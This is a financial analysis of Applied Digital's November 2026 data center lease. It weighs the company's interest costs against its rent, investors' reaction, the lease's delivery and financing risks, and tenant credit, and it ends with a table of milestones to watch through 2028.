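Applied Digital's interest bill exceeds the rent it collects, as critics also point out. For the quarter to 31 August, Prior gives interest of $77.4 million and Scott gives $113.1 million, both against base rent of $65.8 million. The lower figure is probably net of interest earned on the company's cash, since its interest income had risen by $30.5 million in the previous quarter alone. Most of the debt is for buildings that have not opened, so interest would exceed rent at this stage even if every project were profitable.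 The comparison is therefore little help in judging the November lease, but it does show how much the company depends on its cash and on new borrowing until more tenants start paying.

Applied Digital will likely earn a spread on the November lease, but the spread is not guaranteed. The rent is high enough to cover debt at 7%, and over 18 years it would also cover debt at 9.25%. In the first few years, however, a rising rent schedule and expensive debt could leave Applied Digital with nothing after Macquarie's return.

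### How investors reacted

Applied Digital's shares closed at $11.49 on Friday 20 November. On Monday 23 November, when the company announced the lease, they rose as much as 23% during the day, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar, Aktie legt 23 Prozent*, and closed up 20% at $13.82. On Tuesday they fell 12% to $12.22, losing more than two-thirds of Monday's gain.

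Other factors besides the lease were moving the share price. The shares had dropped 18% on the Friday, from about $14.00, and Monday's close did not quite recover the loss. Scott notes that AI shares generally rallied on the Monday, and CoreWeave's shares lost 15% over the same week. It is impossible to say how much of the 20% gain came from the lease. Cummins had also told investors in July to expect an expansion of this size at a higher rent, so some of the good news may already have been in the price.

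Two investment banks cut their price targets for Applied Digital around the announcement. Lucid Capital lowered its target from $83 to $40 on the day of the lease but kept its Buy rating, and Roth Capital lowered its target from $35 to $28 the next day. The new targets were still 227% and 129% above Tuesday's close, respectively. Roth approved of the lease's rent, so the rent was probably not what worried it. Scott attributes investors' caution to the cost of financing the construction.

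Shareholders were cautious compared with what the building could be worth. At 20 times net operating income, the low end of the company's range, a building earning $210 million would be worth $4.2 billion, or about $2.2 billion more than it cost to develop and finance. Based on the 288 million shares outstanding at the end of May, Applied Digital was worth about $3.5 billion at Tuesday's close, only $210 million more than on the Friday before the announcement. Some of the gap may reflect that Macquarie would take part of the $2.2 billion and that the building won't open until 2028. But a gap this wide also suggests that shareholders doubted the multiple, or doubted that the company could finance its buildings without giving much of their value to lenders and new investors.

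## When the rent arrives and what could delay or end it

Applied Digital has to build and finance most of its portfolio before tenants pay for it. About three-quarters of the rent under contract in October is due after May 2031. Its quarterly report of 7 October 2026 listed $35.7 billion in minimum lease payments, which Prior breaks down by fiscal year. The report predates the November lease, so the two columns for that lease below are estimates.

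| Due, $ million | Earlier leases (reported) | November lease: late start, rising rent (inferred) | November lease: early start, flat rent (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | 468 | 0 | 0 |
| Year to May 2028 | 1,580 | 0 | 88 |
| Year to May 2029 | 2,360 | 183 | 300 |
| Two years to May 2031 | About 4,700 (calculated) | 480 | 600 |
| After May 2031 | 26,600 | 4,740 | 4,410 |

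Applied Digital has promised only that delivery will begin in the first half of 2028. In the early case, the first 75 MW opens on 1 January 2028, and rent for the full 150 MW stays flat at $300 million a year. In the late case, the first 75 MW opens on 30 June 2028, and rent for the full 150 MW starts at $231 million a year and rises 3% annually. Both cases assume that the other 75 MW opens three months after the first, because the company also opened its last 150 MW building in two stages. Full rent may therefore not start until the autumn of 2028. The lease would bring in between $87 million and $263 million in calendar 2028.

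Even the $468 million due by May 2027 depends partly on construction. The company had 250 MW running in October. At the first building's rate of $1.76 million per megawatt per year, that capacity earns about $330 million in nine months, which leaves $138 million. To cover that, tenants would have to pay rent on about 200 MW of new capacity from January to May, but management expected to add only about 50 MW by the end of December. So either a lot of capacity opens early in 2027 or tenants owe some of the money in advance.

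### Current rent against current interest

Applied Digital booked $65.8 million of base rent in the quarter to 31 August. Press reports put its interest for the same quarter at both $77.4 million and $113.1 million. The difference is almost certainly capitalized interest, which is interest that a company adds to the cost of buildings under construction instead of recording as an expense. Prior puts capitalized interest for the quarter at $35.7 million, which is exactly the difference between the two figures. That makes the other possible explanation, interest earned on the company's cash, unlikely.

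On this reading, $77.4 million is the expense in the income statement and $113.1 million is the total interest cost. The coupons on the company's three sets of notes support this:

- 9.25% on $2.35 billion: $54 million a quarter.
- 6.75% on $2.15 billion: $36 million.
- 7% on $1.59 billion: $28 million.
- Total: $118 million.

The company sold the 7% notes in June, so the August quarter carried slightly less than the full amount.

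The larger figure is better for judging cash, and base rent covered 58% of it. The smaller figure will rise even if the company doesn't borrow more, because interest on a building becomes an expense once the building opens.

Scott reports that interest and preferred dividends totaled 2.6 times base rent. The ratio is correct only with the larger interest figure: ($113.1 million + $60.1 million) ÷ $65.8 million = 2.6. The $60.1 million is Macquarie's 12.75% preferred dividend, which Applied Digital did not pay in cash, so the ratio overstates the strain on cash that quarter.

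Rent should soon catch up with much of the interest. The $65.8 million is about what 100 MW would earn over the whole quarter plus 75 MW from 30 June, so the newest 75 MW had contributed almost nothing. With all 250 MW running, base rent would be about $110 million a quarter, still a little less than the coupons. The same notes also fund buildings that haven't opened. Once all 600 MW at Polaris Forge 1 and 2 are paying, the comparison looks very different:

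- CoreWeave: 400 MW × $1.83 million = $733 million a year.
- Polaris Forge 2 tenant: 200 MW × $1.67 million = $333 million a year.
- Total: $1,067 million a year, or $267 million a quarter.

That is more than twice the coupons, before running costs. More than 80% of the principal falls due in fiscal 2031 or later, according to Scott. The risk before then is that the buildings open late while the company is still paying interest.

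### What delivery depends on

Applied Digital made the delivery date for the November lease conditional on development milestones, utility arrangements and permits. It has not published the milestones, but construction has to start by the end of April 2027 unless the company can deliver the first phase much earlier than the rest. If the spring passes without a construction start or funding for the building, the delivery date is at risk. A less obvious sign of delay would be a change in wording from "first half of 2028" to "2028".

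Problems with the utility are harder for outsiders to see. The grid connection of roughly 230 MW may require upgrades to transmission lines that the utility controls. A delay might first appear in the utility's filings, or in an announcement that the tenant will get part of the capacity now and the rest later. The company's total for utility power is another figure to watch, since it should rise if some of this lease's power was still missing in November.

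Applied Digital wrote in July that it is working with Base Electron, a power producer in which it has a stake of about 10%, on roughly 1.2 GW of gas-fired generation in the Dakotas. The plants would feed the regional grid, so they could help the Polaris Forge campuses but not a building at Delta Forge 1 or 2, the more likely sites for the November lease.

Permit problems usually become public early, through planning hearings, council votes and lawsuits. A third building at an existing campus should need fewer approvals than a new campus, unless it needs more land or a larger grid connection. Applied Digital argues that its campuses bring communities jobs and tax revenue, and its waterless cooling system should weaken the common objection that data centers use too much water.

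Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, expects politics to slow data center construction, "though probably not until 2028", according to Prior. By then the building leased in November should have its permits and be nearly finished. Political opposition that blocks later projects could help Applied Digital when the lease ends, because the tenant would have fewer places to move, but it would hurt the company's plans for new campuses.

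If the building opens six months late and the 18-year term starts at delivery, the tenant still pays $5.4 billion, but six months later. At a 7% discount rate, the delay lowers the present value of the rent by about 3.3%, or $95 million if the rent rises 3% a year. Interest on $1.59 billion of debt would come to $56 million over those six months, with no rent from the building to cover it. The two losses overlap, so adding them would double-count part of the loss. Any compensation owed to the tenant would be an additional cost.

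### The company's delivery record

Applied Digital has kept close to its published dates so far, but it has finished only two AI buildings.

| Project | Earlier target | Result or latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, first building (100 MW) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened in October 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 1, second building (150 MW) | Mid-2026 | 75 MW on 30 June 2026, the rest by early October |
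| Polaris Forge 1, third building (150 MW) | 2027 | Under construction |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Partly open in late 2026, full in 2027 | First 50 MW probably due by the end of 2026 |
| Delta Forge 2 (210 MW) | First quarter of 2028 | First half of 2028 |

The Polaris Forge 1 targets come from *Q4 2025 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call*, a mid-2025 transcript, and the Polaris Forge 2 target comes from *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The second building was on time only under a generous reading of "mid-2026", because half of its capacity arrived as much as three months after the other half.

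On 8 June Applied Digital expected Delta Forge 2 to begin operations in the first quarter of 2028, but on 27 July it wrote "first half". This could be a small delay, or the company could have given itself more room without changing its plan. Either way, the latest date its guidance allowed moved from the end of March to the end of June. The November lease has the same six-month window, so an opening in June 2028 would still be on time.

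Capacity under contract has grown much faster than capacity in service. By October, the company was operating 250 MW of the 1,410 MW under contract, or 18%. The November lease brings the amount left to deliver to 1,310 MW. Finishing all of it by the end of June 2028 would take about 62 MW a month (1,310 ÷ 21), compared with 21 MW a month over the previous year (250 ÷ 12). Some of the capacity can be delivered after that date, but the company still has to build several times faster than before, and at several campuses at once.

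Management's targets imply a similar jump. It expects to put more than 600 MW into service in the twelve months from October 2026. It is also aiming for annualized net operating income of $1 billion by about July 2027, according to Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. At the portfolio's average rent of $1.71 million per megawatt-year and a 91% margin, that income would require about 640 MW. Both targets are due well before the building leased in November, so they will be an early test of whether the company can build fast enough.

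### What take-or-pay covers

A take-or-pay clause protects Applied Digital only if the building works and the tenant doesn't want to use it. The table is based on the November lease having this clause, which is likely but unconfirmed.

| Event | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|
| The tenant uses only half the capacity | Tenant |
| Market rents fall after delivery | Tenant, until the base term ends |
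| The tenant leaves by choice | Tenant, which owes the remaining rent |
| The building opens late | Landlord |
| The tenant goes bankrupt | Landlord, unless a guarantor pays |
| The tenant does not renew | Landlord |

If the tenant goes bankrupt, its promise to pay all the remaining rent is worth far less, because the US Bankruptcy Code generally limits a landlord's claim for a terminated lease to at most three years' rent, plus whatever the tenant already owed. A guarantee from a solvent parent company therefore protects the landlord much better than a large termination fee.

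Late delivery can also end a lease if the tenant has the termination right mentioned in Applied Digital's annual report. The company might then struggle to find another tenant quickly or on profitable terms, according to the report. Under the company's 7% notes, certain termination fees must go toward retiring that debt unless the company finds a replacement tenant, Prior reports. These disclosures concern the company's leases in general and notes for a CoreWeave building, and the November lease is not known to contain the same terms.

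The rule in the notes would protect lenders more than shareholders. A tenant that chose to leave early in the term would owe a fee of billions of dollars, more than enough to repay the notes, but it would probably owe nothing if it left because the landlord was late.

The damage from a termination would depend on the rental market. Suppose the November tenant left just as the building was finished, and a new tenant took it at the June lease's $1.65 million per megawatt-year. Rent would be $248 million a year. Assuming, as before, a $1.99 billion building and 7% debt, interest and repayment would take $158 million of that. If rent fell to about $1.16 million per megawatt-year, 30% below the June price, it would just cover debt and running costs, leaving nothing for Macquarie and Applied Digital.

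A tenant is most likely to use a right to terminate over late delivery when rents have fallen. It will wait for a late building if capacity is scarce, because it has nowhere better to go. But when capacity is plentiful, it can use a missed deadline to leave an expensive lease and rent for less elsewhere, while the landlord looks for a replacement in the same weak market. Until the building opens, Applied Digital may therefore still carry some of the demand risk that take-or-pay is supposed to remove.

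### How safe the tenants are

The November tenant's credit is probably much better than "investment grade" requires. According to Prior, Cummins said that the roughly 800 MW awaiting project debt is leased to tenants rated AA or better. AA is the third-highest of the ten investment-grade ratings. The hyperscaler with three leases rents all of that capacity, so if it also signed the November lease, the new tenant is rated AA or better.

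CoreWeave is a much weaker credit. Scott reported that investors want a yield of close to 18% on its bonds, which means they see a serious chance of losing money. Prior puts CoreWeave's debt at $66.2 billion at the end of September, up from $18.8 billion a year earlier. The chip maker Nvidia, which has helped finance companies of this type, has said it is looking harder at which ones to support. But CoreWeave has about $132.5 billion of orders from its own customers.

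The guarantees against a CoreWeave default depend on CoreWeave's ability to pay. Besides these and the letter of credit, Applied Digital has some protection from a restructuring that, according to MarketBeat (2026), moved leases to a special-purpose subsidiary rated A3, which is investment grade. Management said this reduced the risk on 250 MW.

A CoreWeave default could stop Applied Digital from finishing the building, though it would not change what the November tenant owes. CoreWeave's rent should reach about $730 million a year when its whole campus is open, more than a third of the revenue analysts expect for Applied Digital in fiscal 2028. Losing that rent in 2027 would leave Applied Digital short of cash and make lenders wary when it needed to fund construction. Once the November tenant's building opens, a CoreWeave default should have less effect on its rent and debt, provided the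 lenders have no claim on Applied Digital's other buildings and the company can keep operating.

Hyperscalers have a milder cash problem. Buchbinder, citing Bloomberg estimates, said that the six largest in the US are expected to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, meaning they would spend more on capital projects such as chips and buildings than their operations bring in. They could close the gap by buying fewer chips and signing fewer leases, which would hurt Applied Digital's next deals much more than this one. Rent of $300 million a year is a small bill for a company of that size. The tenant's long-term finances are a larger uncertainty, since a strong credit rating in 2026 is weak evidence of how the company will be doing in 2046.

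Cummins responds to these worries by saying that Applied Digital should not be grouped with neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. "We're effectively a highly technical real estate business," he told an interviewer on 2 November. When customers need less computing or chip prices fall, a neocloud loses income, but a landlord with a take-or-pay lease keeps collecting rent and the tenant takes the loss.

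Cummins is right about finished buildings with strong tenants, and the November lease should eventually cover one. But Applied Digital has yet to deliver 84% of its contracted capacity, and the protection for that capacity begins when the company delivers it.

### What to watch through 2028

The dates of future company reports below follow its usual calendar, and some of the thresholds are calculations from earlier in this section.

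| Date | Document or event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Capacity in North Dakota | 300 MW in service, up from 250 MW |
| By 31 December 2026 | Another expansion lease | About 100 MW, which would complete the roughly 250 MW management expected to sign by year-end |
| No fixed date | CoreWeave's planned term loan | An interest rate near its 7% to 7.5% target; a much higher one would be a warning |
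| January 2027 | Report for the quarter to 30 November | Base rent of about $97 million to $110 million; minimum lease payments near $41 billion; the new lease's campus and termination terms |
| First quarter of 2027 | Debt for Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 | Whether the sales happen, and at a cost near 7% |
| By 30 April 2027 | Construction of the November building | Work under way, with power, permits and initial funding in place |
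| Second quarter of 2027 | Debt for Delta Forge 2 | The price of borrowing against a lease that starts at about the same time |
| July 2027 | Annual results | Net operating income at a rate of about $1 billion a year; any change to the 2028 dates |
| October 2027 | Quarterly results | At least 850 MW in service (250 + 600) |
| By 31 December 2027 | Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and CoreWeave's last building | First operations at all three; Polaris Forge 2 fully open |
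| 31 March 2028 | Delta Forge 2 | Whether it met its original first-quarter date |
| 30 June 2028 | Delta Forge 2 and the November lease | First capacity ready for both tenants; after this date, either one is late |
| October 2028 to January 2029 | Quarterly reports | All 150 MW delivered, and rent from the lease at $58 million to $75 million a quarter |

The lower end of the base-rent range for January assumes that rent on the newest 75 MW did not start until 7 October. A figure below $97 million would mean that the capacity is bringing in less rent than the first building did, or that tenants start paying later than the company's announcements suggest.
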